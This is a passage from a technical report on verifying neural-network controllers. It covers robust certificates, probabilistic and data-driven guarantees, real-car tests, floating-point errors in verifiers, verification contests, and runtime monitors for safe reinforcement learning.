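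Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, replied in the same issue. He accepted the simulations but thought the explanation missed part of the problem. A constant reference contains enough information to determine one gain, but this controller adjusts two. A sufficiently strong, slow sinusoid would determine both. He added that several practical systems already monitor the signal and stop adapting when it is uninformative, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues agreed that informative signals help, but pointed out that the signal must also be slow, because the sinusoid at 16.1 radians per second is informative by the usual measure and still destabilising.

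Another remedy is to keep the gains within fixed bounds. A lower limit of −10 for kᵧ would stop the drift before it reached −17, but choosing that limit requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the model omits. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses bounds of this kind to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems whose state variables can all be measured. Altın and Barton constructed a similar failure for adaptive iterative learning control, in which a machine repeats a task and corrects itself between attempts rather than continuously.

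In a later review, *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), Brian Anderson found practitioners' distrust of adaptive control justified and explained several of the field's failures and their remedies. (He is not the Anderson of the cart-pole equations.) He points out that a model identified from data is valid only for a limited range of controllers. This also matters for reinforcement learning because training keeps changing the policy, so a model fitted to data from an early policy may be a poor basis for a proof about the final one.

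### Does a large certified region help?

A large certified region looks like a sign of a robust policy, but the two are separate properties. Compare two systems with a single state variable:

- ds/dt = −0.01s converges to zero from every state.
- ds/dt = −10s + 10s³ converges only from states between −1 and 1.

Suppose both models omitted a term of 0.02s. The first system becomes ds/dt = 0.01s and diverges from every state except zero. The second still converges from any state between −0.999 and 0.999. If the models instead omitted a constant term of 0.02, the first system would settle at s = 2 and the second at about 0.002.

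The pendulum behaves similarly. Raising its torque limit from 0.75 to 6 newton-metres enlarged the certified region from V < 3.4 to V < 218. But with either limit, the upright position becomes unstable at the same mass (0.245 kg) and delay (0.162 seconds), because the torque limit doesn't affect small motions.

A larger certified region for the cart-pole therefore does not mean that the policy tolerates more model error. That tolerance depends on how fast V falls relative to how steep it is, as in the ratio of 4.333 to 1.414 for the pendulum. A verifier that checks only whether V falls will accept a policy under which V barely falls, and training for the largest possible region may well produce such a policy.

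## Can one proof cover a range of possible systems?

The previous section took a finished proof and measured how much model error it could absorb. Engineers can also work the other way round. They state in advance which systems the proof must cover, then design the policy and the certificate for all of them. In the template from the first section, F then contains many dynamics functions instead of one, and the Lyapunov condition becomes

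∇V(s) · f(s, π(s)) < 0 for every f in F and every state s in the region except the goal.

A proof of this kind is useful only if the real machine's dynamics belong to F, so it matters how engineers describe F. They can give ranges for the parameters, a limit on the error, a probability distribution for the disturbances, or a set of measurements that the dynamics must fit.

### A range of parameters

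Suppose we know only that the pendulum's mass lies between 0.15 and 0.19 kg. We can cover the whole range by checking only its two endpoints. The mass enters the equation for dω/dt only through 1/m, so at any given state, dV/dt is a straight-line function of 1/m. If dV/dt is negative at both endpoints, it is negative everywhere in between. The V from the hand proof falls at both 0.15 kg and 0.19 kg, so it falls for every mass in the range.

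When several parameters all enter linearly, a verifier checks the corners of the parameter set. For parameters that enter nonlinearly, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* suggests searching over states and parameters together, so each unknown parameter adds as much computation as an extra state variable.

The same V has to work at every corner. It isn't enough for each corner to be stable by itself, as this system with an unknown p between 0 and 1 shows:

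dx/dt = −x + 4(1 − p)y and dy/dt = −y + 4px.

The system is stable at p = 0, where y decays to zero and x follows, and at p = 1, where the roles are swapped. At p = ½, the equations are dx/dt = −x + 2y and dy/dt = −y + 2x, and a nonzero state with x = y grows exponentially. The system is unstable for every p between 0.07 and 0.93. No single V can decrease along trajectories at both p = 0 and p = 1, because it would then also decrease at every p in between, including those where the system is unstable.

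A shared V still decreases if the parameter changes during the run, which is a stronger guarantee than most engineers need. Requiring one can therefore be too strict: the V from the hand proof fails for some of the heavier pendulums in the previous section, even though they are stable.

### Bounded errors and quadratic constraints

Friction, wind and errors from simplifying the equations rarely come down to a few unknown parameters. A more general description adds an unknown term w to the model, ds/dt = f(s, u) + w, and assumes only that its size is at most ε(s). The worst possible w points in the direction in which V rises fastest, so V falls under every allowed w if

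∇V(s) · f(s, π(s)) + ε(s)‖∇V(s)‖ < 0,

where ‖∇V‖ is the length of the gradient. This is a robust Lyapunov condition. The unknown w has disappeared from it, and a verifier can check it like an ordinary one.

For models that are linear apart from w, control engineers usually write the limit on w as a quadratic constraint, an inequality between squares. Take a system with one state variable,

ds/dt = s + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.5|s|,

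which runs away from zero if left alone. The limit on w is the same as 0.25s² − w² ≥ 0. Suppose the controller is u = −2s, and we want to show that V = s² shrinks at a rate of at least V, so that dV/dt + V ≤ 0.

1. With this controller, ds/dt = −s + w, so dV/dt + V = −s² + 2sw.
2. That expression is positive for some values of w, for example w = s. We only need it to be negative or zero for the allowed ones.
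3. Add twice the constraint: −s² + 2sw + 2(0.25s² − w²) = −½(s − 2w)².
4. The result is never positive. For every allowed w, the part we added is zero or positive, so the original expression can't be positive either.

The general method, called the S-procedure, is to search for a multiplier (here 2) that makes the sum negative or zero everywhere. The multiplier λ in sum-of-squares proofs serves the same purpose. With many state variables, the search becomes a convex problem, and a solver can find V and a linear controller at the same time. The proof also allows w to depend on the state, the action and the time in any way, as long as it stays within the limit.

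### Correcting a network's actions

Classical robust controllers are usually linear and can perform poorly when conditions are normal. *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) keeps the classical certificate but replaces the controller with a neural network. The solver first finds V together with a robust linear controller. The network then outputs an action, and a final layer moves it to the nearest action that makes V fall fast enough under the worst allowed error.

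In the one-variable example, that condition is u ≤ −2s when s is positive. If s = 0.2, the action must be at most −0.4, so the layer keeps a network output of −0.7 but changes an output of −0.1 to −0.4.

This is called a projection layer. At least one action is always allowed, because the linear controller's action qualifies. When the limit on w doesn't depend on the action, the correction needs only a single ReLU unit. On cart-pole the limit does depend on the action, so the layer solves a small convex problem at each step. Training passes through the layer, so the network learns to perform well with the corrections in place. The guarantee also holds for every version of the policy during training.

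Donti and colleagues modeled cart-pole as a linear system plus a bounded error that covers the nonlinear part of the equations. They measured each controller's cost (lower is better) under the ordinary dynamics and then under a disturbance designed to worsen that controller's performance as much as possible within that bound.

| Cart-pole controller | Proved stable for the set | Cost, ordinary | Cost, worst disturbance found |
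|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | No | 36.3 | Unstable |
| Network trained with known dynamics | No | 3.6 | Unstable |
| Network trained by reinforcement learning | No | 7.2 | 172.1 |
| Network trained against an adversary | No | 8.3 | 41.2 |
| Robust LQR | Yes | 10.2 | 42.2 |
| Projected network, known dynamics | Yes | 9.7 | 50.0 |
| Projected network, reinforcement learning | Yes | 8.4 | 16.3 |

The guarantee raised the ordinary cost from 7.2 to 8.4 for the network trained by reinforcement learning, and from 3.6 to 9.7 for the one trained with known dynamics. The 9.7 is hardly better than the cost under robust LQR.

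The guarantee covers stability but gives no useful bound on control cost. On a simulated microgrid, a small electricity network, the projected networks stayed stable under attack, but their control costs were about eight or nine times that of robust LQR (7.68 and 8.91 against 0.99). The network trained against an adversary had no stability proof and did well on cart-pole, but the same training method produced unstable controllers for two randomly generated linear systems.

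The theorem assumes that the set of allowed actions has no force limit, so the layer may command more force than a motor can deliver. It also assumes that the layer corrects the action continuously, whereas the cart-pole simulation advanced in steps of 0.05 seconds.

### What a wider set costs

In the one-variable system, suppose the error is at most c|s| and the force u can't exceed 1 in either direction. To make V fall at the same rate as before, the controller must push back with a force of at least (1.5 + c)|s|. The certified region ends where this force reaches 1, at |s| = 1/(1.5 + c), so the region shrinks as the set of possible systems grows.

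The last column of the table measures performance with no error. It gives the integral of s² + u² for runs that start close enough to zero that the force limit doesn't matter. Without a robustness requirement, the controller that minimizes this integral is u = −2.41s.

| Error limit c | Force required | Certified region | Extra cost without any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5\|s\| | ±0.67 | None |
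| 0.5 | 2\|s\| | ±0.50 | None |
| 2 | 3.5\|s\| | ±0.29 | 10% |
| 4 | 5.5\|s\| | ±0.18 | 44% |

Up to c ≈ 0.9, robustness doesn't reduce performance, because the best-performing controller already pushes hard enough. But the guaranteed region shrinks as soon as c rises above zero. A better proof could recover only part of this loss, because when |s| is greater than 1/(1 + c), the worst error overpowers the motor whatever the policy does. With c = 4, for example, no controller can guarantee anything beyond ±0.2.

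Choosing a very large set just to be safe is therefore a mistake. When c is large enough, the proof covers almost any machine but very few starting states.

### Neural Lyapunov functions with disturbances

Quadratic constraints work best with linear models and a quadratic V. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions* instead trains neural networks for both V and the policy and checks the robust Lyapunov condition on the full nonlinear equations.

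Its networks have a built-in limit on how steep they can be, which also limits their curvature. The verifier divides the state space into boxes, evaluates an expression at the centre of each, and bounds how much it could change before the edge. If this bound uses only the maximum slope, the margin of error is proportional to the width of the box. If it uses the slope at the centre and the maximum curvature, the margin is proportional to the square of the width. Boxes a tenth as wide then have a hundredth of the error, so the verifier needs far fewer boxes than it would using the maximum slope alone. The decrease condition has kinks, caused for example by the force limits, so it needs a specially adapted bound.

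The table gives the time taken to check that V falls under every allowed disturbance, for the smallest networks tested.

| System | State variables | New verifier on a GPU | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | About 989 s, but over an hour in 2 of 4 trials |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 13 s | Over 4 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8.4 minutes | Over 6 hours |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours | Over 12 hours |

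The verifier α,β-CROWN took 4.4 seconds on the pendulum but failed to produce valid bounds for cart-pole and the quadrotor. Using a deeper network for V raised the cart-pole time from 13 to 78 seconds but enlarged the certified region only from 5.36 to 5.43 percent of the checked box. An LQR controller's region covered 0.19 percent.

This cart-pole proof covers only a tiny disturbance, which represents friction with a coefficient of 0.001. That is a force of about 0.02 newtons, roughly the weight of two grams, while the motor can push with 80 newtons. The proof also excludes a ball of radius 0.05 around the goal, as is usual.

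A smaller problem arises close to that ball. The verifier may report success if the condition fails by no more than one millionth, but at the ball's edge the condition only requires V to fall at half a millionth per second. The verifier could therefore report success even if V is rising very slowly there.

### Random disturbances

A worst-case proof must assume that every gust of wind is as bad as possible. If the disturbances are random and their distribution is known, the certificate only has to fall on average. According to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), barrier certificates for random systems usually have to be non-increasing in expectation, and they bound the probability of reaching a bad state.

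In one common form, the certificate is a function B with three properties:

- B(s) ≥ 0 at every state.
- B(s) ≥ 1 at every bad state.
- From every state that isn't bad, the expected value of B at the next state is at most B(s).

A random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is called a supermartingale, so B is a supermartingale certificate. It proves that the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most B(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state:

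1. Follow the system and stop the clock if it reaches a bad state. The average of B over all possible runs never rises, so after any number of steps it is at most B(s₀).
2. Runs that have reached a bad state contribute at least 1 each to this average, and all other runs contribute at least 0. The average is therefore at least as large as the fraction of runs that have failed.
3. That fraction is at most B(s₀) after every number of steps, so the limit also holds for unlimited time.

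Suppose a controller halves the deviation s at each step, unless a gust arrives and makes it 40 percent larger. Gusts arrive half the time, independently, and a deviation of 1 or more counts as failure. A worst-case proof of safety is impossible, because a gust at every step would drive s past any limit. But on average each step multiplies |s| by (0.5 + 1.4)/2 = 0.95, so B = |s| is a certificate that, starting from s = 0.1, the probability of ever failing is at most 10 percent.

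A different certificate, B = |s|^1.466, lowers the bound to 3.4 percent. Its value stays almost exactly level on average, so the proof tolerates hardly any increase in how often gusts arrive. With B = |s|, the proof holds if gusts arrive up to 5/9 of the time (56 percent). Both proofs also assume that gusts are independent. If gusts come in long clusters, the expected value of B can rise during a storm, and neither proof applies.

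In this example the disturbance vanishes at the goal. If it doesn't, B usually rises a little near the goal, by at most c per step, and the bound becomes B(s₀) + cT for T steps. Such bounds can be very loose. For example, suppose sₜ₊₁ = 0.9sₜ + w, where w is normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.01, and deviations of 0.2 or more are bad. With B = s²/0.04, c is 0.0025, so the bound for 100 steps starting at the goal is 25 percent, while the true probability is far below one in a billion.

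### Dynamics learned from data

Engineers can also use measurements to narrow the set F of possible systems. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) assumes that the equations of motion are a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights. For the pendulum, the functions could be sin θ, ω and u. Three suitable noise-free measurements would then determine the weights exactly. With noise, F contains every model consistent with the data.

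The list of functions may include unnecessary ones, but a missing one can invalidate the proof. The list for the pendulum has no term for a torque that arrives late, for instance, so F would not include the delayed pendulum however much data was collected. Hu and colleagues also cover the zone around the goal that most neural-network proofs leave out. They use a solver for the outer region and separately analyse the linearised system close to the goal.

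A Gaussian process doesn't need such a list. It is a statistical model that predicts the value of an unknown function at every point, along with a standard deviation σ that is small near the measurements and large far from them. After Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, had used one to find the region of attraction of a fixed controller, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, extended the approach to a policy that improves as it learns. Their method needs a Lyapunov function and a policy that is already stable close to the goal, and then repeats these steps:

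1. For each state on a grid, predict the next state under the policy and add a margin of β standard deviations for the model's uncertainty. This gives an upper limit on V at the next state.
2. Find the largest sublevel set in which that limit is below the current V, with some room to spare for the states between the grid points.
3. Look for actions that keep the system inside this set even in the worst case. Among these, try the one whose result is most uncertain, and measure what happens.
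4. Update the Gaussian process and the policy with the new measurement.

For example, let V = |s|, and suppose the model predicts a move from s = 1 to 0.8. If σ is 0.15 and β is 2, V could be as high as 1.1 after the step, so the state isn't certified. If nearby measurements reduce σ to 0.05, this upper bound falls to 0.9. If the grid is fine enough to need a margin of only 0.06, the state can now be added to the certified region, because 0.9 is below 0.94. The region grows from data collected inside it, so the system never has to visit an uncertified state.

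The guarantee requires that the dynamics and the policy change no faster than a known rate as the state changes, which rules out sudden jumps such as a foot hitting the ground. For the Gaussian process to give valid limits, the model's error must also have a known maximum complexity, in a precise mathematical sense. The data cannot establish this maximum, because the error could always have a narrow spike between two measurements. Donti and colleagues point out that a simple limit on the size of the error, as in their own method, allows jumps.

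Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with limited torque. The initial model had too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

The experiment used β = 2 because the theoretical value was so conservative that learning would have been slow. The theoretical value makes all the limits hold at once with high probability, whereas β = 2 only makes each limit hold with high probability individually, which is a much weaker guarantee. If the errors are normally distributed, about 45 of every 1,000 predictions would fall outside their limits. The experiment therefore loses the guarantee that the whole region is safe, although V would not necessarily rise at the states where those predictions fail.

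### Calibration runs

Test runs can also give a limit on the model error, without any assumption about smoothness. For example, an engineer could record the largest model error in each of 19 runs that were not used to build the model. If a 20th run is of the same kind, it is as likely as any of the others to have the largest error, so the probability that its error exceeds those of the other 19 is at most 1 in 20.

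Suppose the largest error in 19 runs of the pendulum was an acceleration of 1 radian per second squared. There is then at least a 95 percent probability that the error in the next run will not exceed this value, in which case the previous section's bound limits the tilt to about 19 degrees once the pendulum has settled. With fewer than 19 runs, this method gives no finite limit at the 95 percent level.

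*Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran, 2025) gives a guarantee for policies that follow a path using an imperfect model. A policy is contracting if, under a suitable measure of distance, the gap between the system and any path it can follow shrinks at a rate of at least λ. Model error widens the gap, and the two effects balance when the gap is about the error divided by λ. The paper's theorem combines this with a limit on the model error, obtained from calibration runs, to bound the long-run tracking error with a chosen probability.

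As printed, the theorem divides the square root of the summed squared errors by the number of steps. This goes to zero as the number of steps grows whenever the tracking error stays bounded, so the inequality is true but uninformative. Dividing by the square root of the number of steps instead gives the root-mean-square error, presumably the intended quantity.

The theorem also assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect the probabilities. A worn motor or a new policy can break this assumption. Cho and colleagues assume exchangeability for a contracting policy, then assume that the policy trained by reinforcement learning tracks the path better than the contracting policy does. The calibration runs do not establish either assumption.

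Even when the assumptions hold, the 95 percent guarantee applies to one new run. Over 100 new runs, about five could exceed the limit. A worst-case proof, by contrast, covers every run of every system in F.

### Training on varied simulations

The most common way to prepare a policy for an uncertain system is domain randomisation, which involves no proof. The training program changes the simulator's masses, friction and other parameters from run to run, so the policy has to work with all of these variations. This often makes the policy more likely to work on a real machine. Success on new, randomly drawn simulators also gives an upper bound on how often the policy fails on simulators of that kind, just as test runs do.

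However, the real machine is a single system and may be one of the exceptions. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) points out that the worst case may lie between the sampled models. In the system with the unknown p, for instance, tests at p = 0 and p = 1 would both succeed, although most values in between are unstable. The paper also criticises domain randomisation for treating all models equally, which can make training inefficient or the policy overcautious.

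One paper's method trains the policy more often on the dynamics models where it does worst. It aims for a high reward under every model within a certain distance of the training model, and uses a formula that reduces the search for the worst of these models to a single number. The paper argues that this protects the policy beyond the sampled models.

That argument has a gap for deterministic simulators, because the distance it uses, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite whenever a model can produce a next state that has zero probability under the training model. For example, if the training model is a mixture of pendulums with masses of 0.15 and 0.19 kg, it has only two possible next states from a given state and action. A pendulum of 0.17 kg generally moves to a third, so its distance from the training model is infinite and exceeds any finite limit the method sets. The two-corner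 check at the start of this section covers this pendulum because it treats the mass as an interval.

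## Do the guarantees hold on real machines?

Researchers have to run a real machine to find out whether it fits the assumptions of a proof. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) proved that neural-network controllers for a small racing car were safe in a model, then tested the proof's assumptions by driving the car.

### A racing car steered by laser

The car drives around a square circuit of hallways. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures distances of up to 5 metres along 1,081 laser rays. Ten times a second, the network receives some of these distances and outputs a steering angle of up to 15 degrees. The throttle is fixed, which gives a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

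The proof needed a model of the car's motion and a model of its sensor. The sensor model uses the positions of the car and the walls to calculate what each ray should read. Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve controllers that each used 21 rays. For each controller, they tried to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide range in the middle of the hallway stays at least 30 centimetres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take one corner.

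The verifier, Verisig, succeeded for seven of the twelve controllers. It had to divide the starting range into pieces 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres wide, and with the smaller pieces a single proof took about 115 hours of computing. The network accounted for about a tenth of the verification time. Most of the computation came from the rays, because a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls and the verifier must follow both cases. With 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of 100 pieces for one controller, and with 61 it finished none.

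Each of the twelve controllers then drove the real car twenty times in hallways of the same dimensions, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with none covered. The table groups the controllers by the outcome of their proofs.

| Controllers | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, nothing covered |
|---|---|---|
| Five proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
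| Two proved only with 0.2 cm pieces | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Five not proved | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| All twelve | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

A real run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is easier than staying 30 centimetres away. Even so, the proved controllers crashed in 6 of 70 runs with the surfaces covered and in 23 of 70 with them uncovered.

Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to the LiDAR. When a ray bounces off a shiny surface, the sensor detects nothing in that direction, so the network receives a scan with a gap where the wall should be. This happened occasionally even with the surfaces covered. When they removed five rays around the corner in simulation, the same controllers that had crashed in reality crashed there too. One of the proved controllers with the smaller pieces was safe in only 24 percent of these simulated runs. They tried and failed to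 train a network that could cope with missing rays. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) compares real scans with ideal ones from the same position and finds the same gaps.

They also conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces were covered. The table doesn't support this, because 90 percent of the unproved controllers' runs were safe, compared with 91 percent for the proved ones. The covered runs do show that the model was fairly accurate without reflections.

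How hard a proof was to find seems to be a better guide to a controller's performance in practice than whether Verisig found one. A controller whose proof needs smaller pieces tends to react strongly to small changes in its input, and the two controllers of this kind did worst when nothing was covered. But one algorithm trained all five controllers in the first row and another trained both in the second, so the difference in performance may be due to the algorithm instead.

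A proof could account for reflections by including them in the sensor model. But if any five of the 21 rays could fail at once, each scan would have 20,349 possible combinations of five failed rays. A verifier could instead assume that every ray may return any distance between the true one and 5 metres. This is much simpler, but it includes scans that show no walls, and no controller can steer safely using those.

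*Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (2025) uses neural networks to learn certificates of input-to-state stability directly from noisy real-world data instead of from a model of the robot. Input-to-state stability means that small disturbances cause only small deviations. A certificate learned this way reflects any faults that occurred while the data was recorded, but like other guarantees learned from data, it needs an assumption about states the robot never visited.

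### Rounding and the order of addition

Even with perfect sensors, the program on the machine may not compute the function in the proof. Computers usually store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of digits. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 has too many digits to store and is rounded to 2²⁴, while double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in either format.

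The two-question cart-pole tree from the first section pushes left if θ ≤ −0.014. Suppose θ is −0.01399999998 and ω is zero. In double precision, θ is just above the threshold and the tree pushes right. In single precision, θ and the threshold round to the same number, so the tree pushes left. A proof can guard against this by allowing either push when θ is very close to the threshold.

A controller with a smooth output is less sensitive to rounding. If rounding changes the torque on the inverted pendulum by a millionth of a newton-metre, V still falls until the state is within about 0.00001 of the goal, by the bound from the section on model mismatch. Rounding is mainly a danger when a proof has almost no margin.

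Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases in image classifiers. The verifier MIPVerify had declared that no permitted change to certain images would alter the network's answer. Their attack had three steps:

1. Adjust the brightness of an image until MIPVerify can only just prove the property.
2. Within the permitted changes, find the version of the image that comes closest to being misclassified.
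3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to its pixels until the running program gives a wrong answer.

Tests with 32 images from each of two data sets, on five implementations of the same networks, found a wrong answer in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast method of computing convolutions, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

The verifier CROWN, which uses looser bounds, proved the property for 29 of the 32 original images in one data set but for none of the adjusted ones. The looser bounds left a margin that happened to cover the rounding errors. This protection isn't reliable, because Jia and Rinard then built a network for which CROWN also certified a false property.

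The networks of Szász and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, contain a unit that computes a sum like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, whose result switches on a hidden behaviour. On a graphics processor, one of these networks classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in batches of ten but 0.11 percent one at a time, because the batch size changed the order of addition. All ten verifier set-ups missed the hidden behaviour in the hardest of these tests and in the test based on precision.

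Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the proof would then apply to a network computed exactly, which nobody runs. Szász and colleagues think that a verifier can prove guarantees about the real program if the program always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the program's order, precision and rounding. Those conditions are more realistic for a small controller on a dedicated chip than for a large network on shared hardware.

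Another approach is to verify the code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single activation functions to whole networks. These tools can model floating-point arithmetic but scale poorly to large networks. However, many verified controllers, such as those of Shi and colleagues, are much smaller.

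### Quantised weights and sampling time

Engineers often quantise a network, rounding its weights to a coarse grid so that it runs on a cheaper chip. Quantisation can also remove the floating-point problem. Jia and Rinard suggest making every weight a multiple of one step size and every activation a multiple of another. Every exact result is then a multiple of the product of the two step sizes. If the floating-point error is always less than half that product, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result.

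A network quantised after the proof is a different policy. For the pendulum controller u = −1.2θ − 0.1ω, rounding both coefficients to the nearest multiple of 0.25 gives u = −1.25θ, so the controller no longer responds to angular velocity. The V from the hand proof still falls everywhere, because friction supplies enough damping. Rounding to whole numbers instead gives u = −θ, and V then rises in some states, although the pendulum is still stable. To keep the guarantee, an engineer has to repeat the proof for the quantised policy.

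Timing also affects the closed loop, because the hand proof assumes that the torque changes continuously. If a computer holds the torque constant between measurements, the pendulum remains stable for small motions as long as the interval is shorter than about 0.40 seconds. A controller that normally runs every 0.05 seconds stays well below this limit unless another program keeps its processor busy.

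### Mistakes in the verifiers

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often verifiers give incorrect results. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and had one result counted as incorrect. NeuralSAT solved 2,637 and had 94 incorrect results, while nnenum solved 1,378 and had 58. The incorrect results include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they don't measure soundness alone.

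The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no incorrect results. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software written by an AI from people's instructions. If nobody has read all of a verifier's code, its users need another reason to trust its output.

The contest can miss false proofs. The right answer to a problem is often unknown, so the organisers can usually reject a tool's claim to have proved a property only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. *SoundnessBench* avoids this problem by planting counterexamples in advance. Tools can also gain from guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so any kind of guess that is right more than 15 times out of 16 raises a tool's score on average.

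Rounding also complicates the judging of contests between verification tools. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the organisers computed the network's outputs with one fixed program, and a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if those outputs violated the property with no tolerance applied.

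### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also output its proof for a separate program to check. For example, the ReLU unit from the section on neural networks computes h = max(0, z) with z = 2θ − ω + 0.1, where θ and ω are between 0 and 0.2. The claim to be proved is that h never exceeds 0.5.

1. If z is negative, h is 0.
2. Otherwise, h = 2θ − ω + 0.1. Taking the inequality θ ≤ 0.2 twice and −ω ≤ 0 once gives h ≤ 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.5.

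The written proof consists of the two cases and the multipliers 2 and 1. To check it, a program only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and add up the inequalities using exact fractions. Finding the cases and multipliers for a whole network may take a large, heavily optimised verifier, but a correct checker will reject any false claim that results from a bug in that verifier. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term requirement for the contest.

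Checking a proof doesn't show whether its claim is the right one. Some earlier stability proofs concerned goals that were not equilibria, and checking every step would not have revealed the mistake.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends proof-checking from the model to the running program. It generates executable controllers and monitors from a verified model, using three theorem provers so that users have to trust as little unproved software as possible. One of these, KeYmaera X, proves the model safe. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the project also built a verified checker for KeYmaera X's proofs and used interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with a range that contains the true value.

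Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. They generate their controllers from a model, so the test provides little evidence about policies learned by trial and error. Their method still relies on the physical world following the model, which the monitors check while the robot runs.

### Checking the model while the machine runs

The monitors come from a method that Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, explain with a water tank. The level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. A controller chooses the net inflow f, between −1 and 1 litres per second, and chooses again after at most ε seconds. The tank can't overflow if

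f ≤ (m − x)/ε,

because even a full ε seconds at this rate raises the level only to m.

ModelPlex turns the safety proof into conditions that a program can check at every step. For the tank, they amount to two checks:

- Before the controller's choice takes effect, f must be at least −1 and at most 1 and (m − x)/ε.
- At the next measurement, the new level must equal x + ft, where t is the time since the last one and is at most ε.

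The first check works like a shield, so the controller can be an unverified neural network. The second compares the system's physical behavior with the model. If both checks pass at every step, the proof applies to the run so far. If either fails, a fallback controller takes over, for example by draining the tank.

A real sensor would almost never read exactly x + ft, so the model has to allow for some measurement error. Too small an allowance makes the fallback keep interrupting unnecessarily, while a large one means that the proof has to cover more possible behaviour and the controller must keep the level lower.

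### Learning under a monitor

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) used these monitors during training. As long as the last transition fits the model, the learning program may choose only actions proved safe. If the transition doesn't fit, the program may choose any action, because the proof no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer proved that the system stays safe throughout training if the model is accurate.

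They tested the method on a simulated car following another and compared it with ordinary Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error. After training, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting states. The table shows the outcomes after 100,000 training steps.

| Method | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitor, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
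| Ordinary Q-learning, same conditions | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitor, random disturbances | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Ordinary Q-learning, random disturbances | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The model did not allow for the disturbances, which had a 5 percent probability of moving the cars two units closer together and caused all five of the monitored policy's crashes. Ordinary Q-learning is a weak comparison, because it crashed almost as often after 100,000 steps as after 1,000 and had evidently learned very little. The monitored policy hadn't learned to follow well either. It lost the other car from 96 percent of the starting states, which is safe but of little use as cruise control.

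Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the program for returning to states that fit the model. At their highest disturbance setting, this reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with several candidates, each with its own safety proof. The program takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and drops a candidate when an observation contradicts it. The car from the shield example needs 25 metres to stop, but if its brakes might be only half as strong, it must leave 50 metres until an observation rules that out.

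This method is safe as long as one of the candidates is accurate and some action is always safe under all the remaining candidates. Adding candidates makes the first condition more likely to hold and the second less likely. In a simulated car-following task where an unknown factor multiplied the acceleration, this method had no crashes in 1,000 training runs, compared with 204 for the 2018 method.

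Both sets of experiments were simulations. In the 2019 experiments, the authors translated the monitors into Python by hand, a step the proofs did not cover. They note that a verified way to compile such models exists.

### When the alarm comes too late

A monitor can report a mismatch only after the mismatch has affected a measurement. Suppose the water tank holds at most 100 litres, the level is 99.7 and the controller acts every half second. The rule allows an inflow of 0.6 litres per second. If a faulty valve lets in another 0.3 litres per second, the next measurement is 100.15 litres, so the tank has already overflowed when the monitor detects the error.

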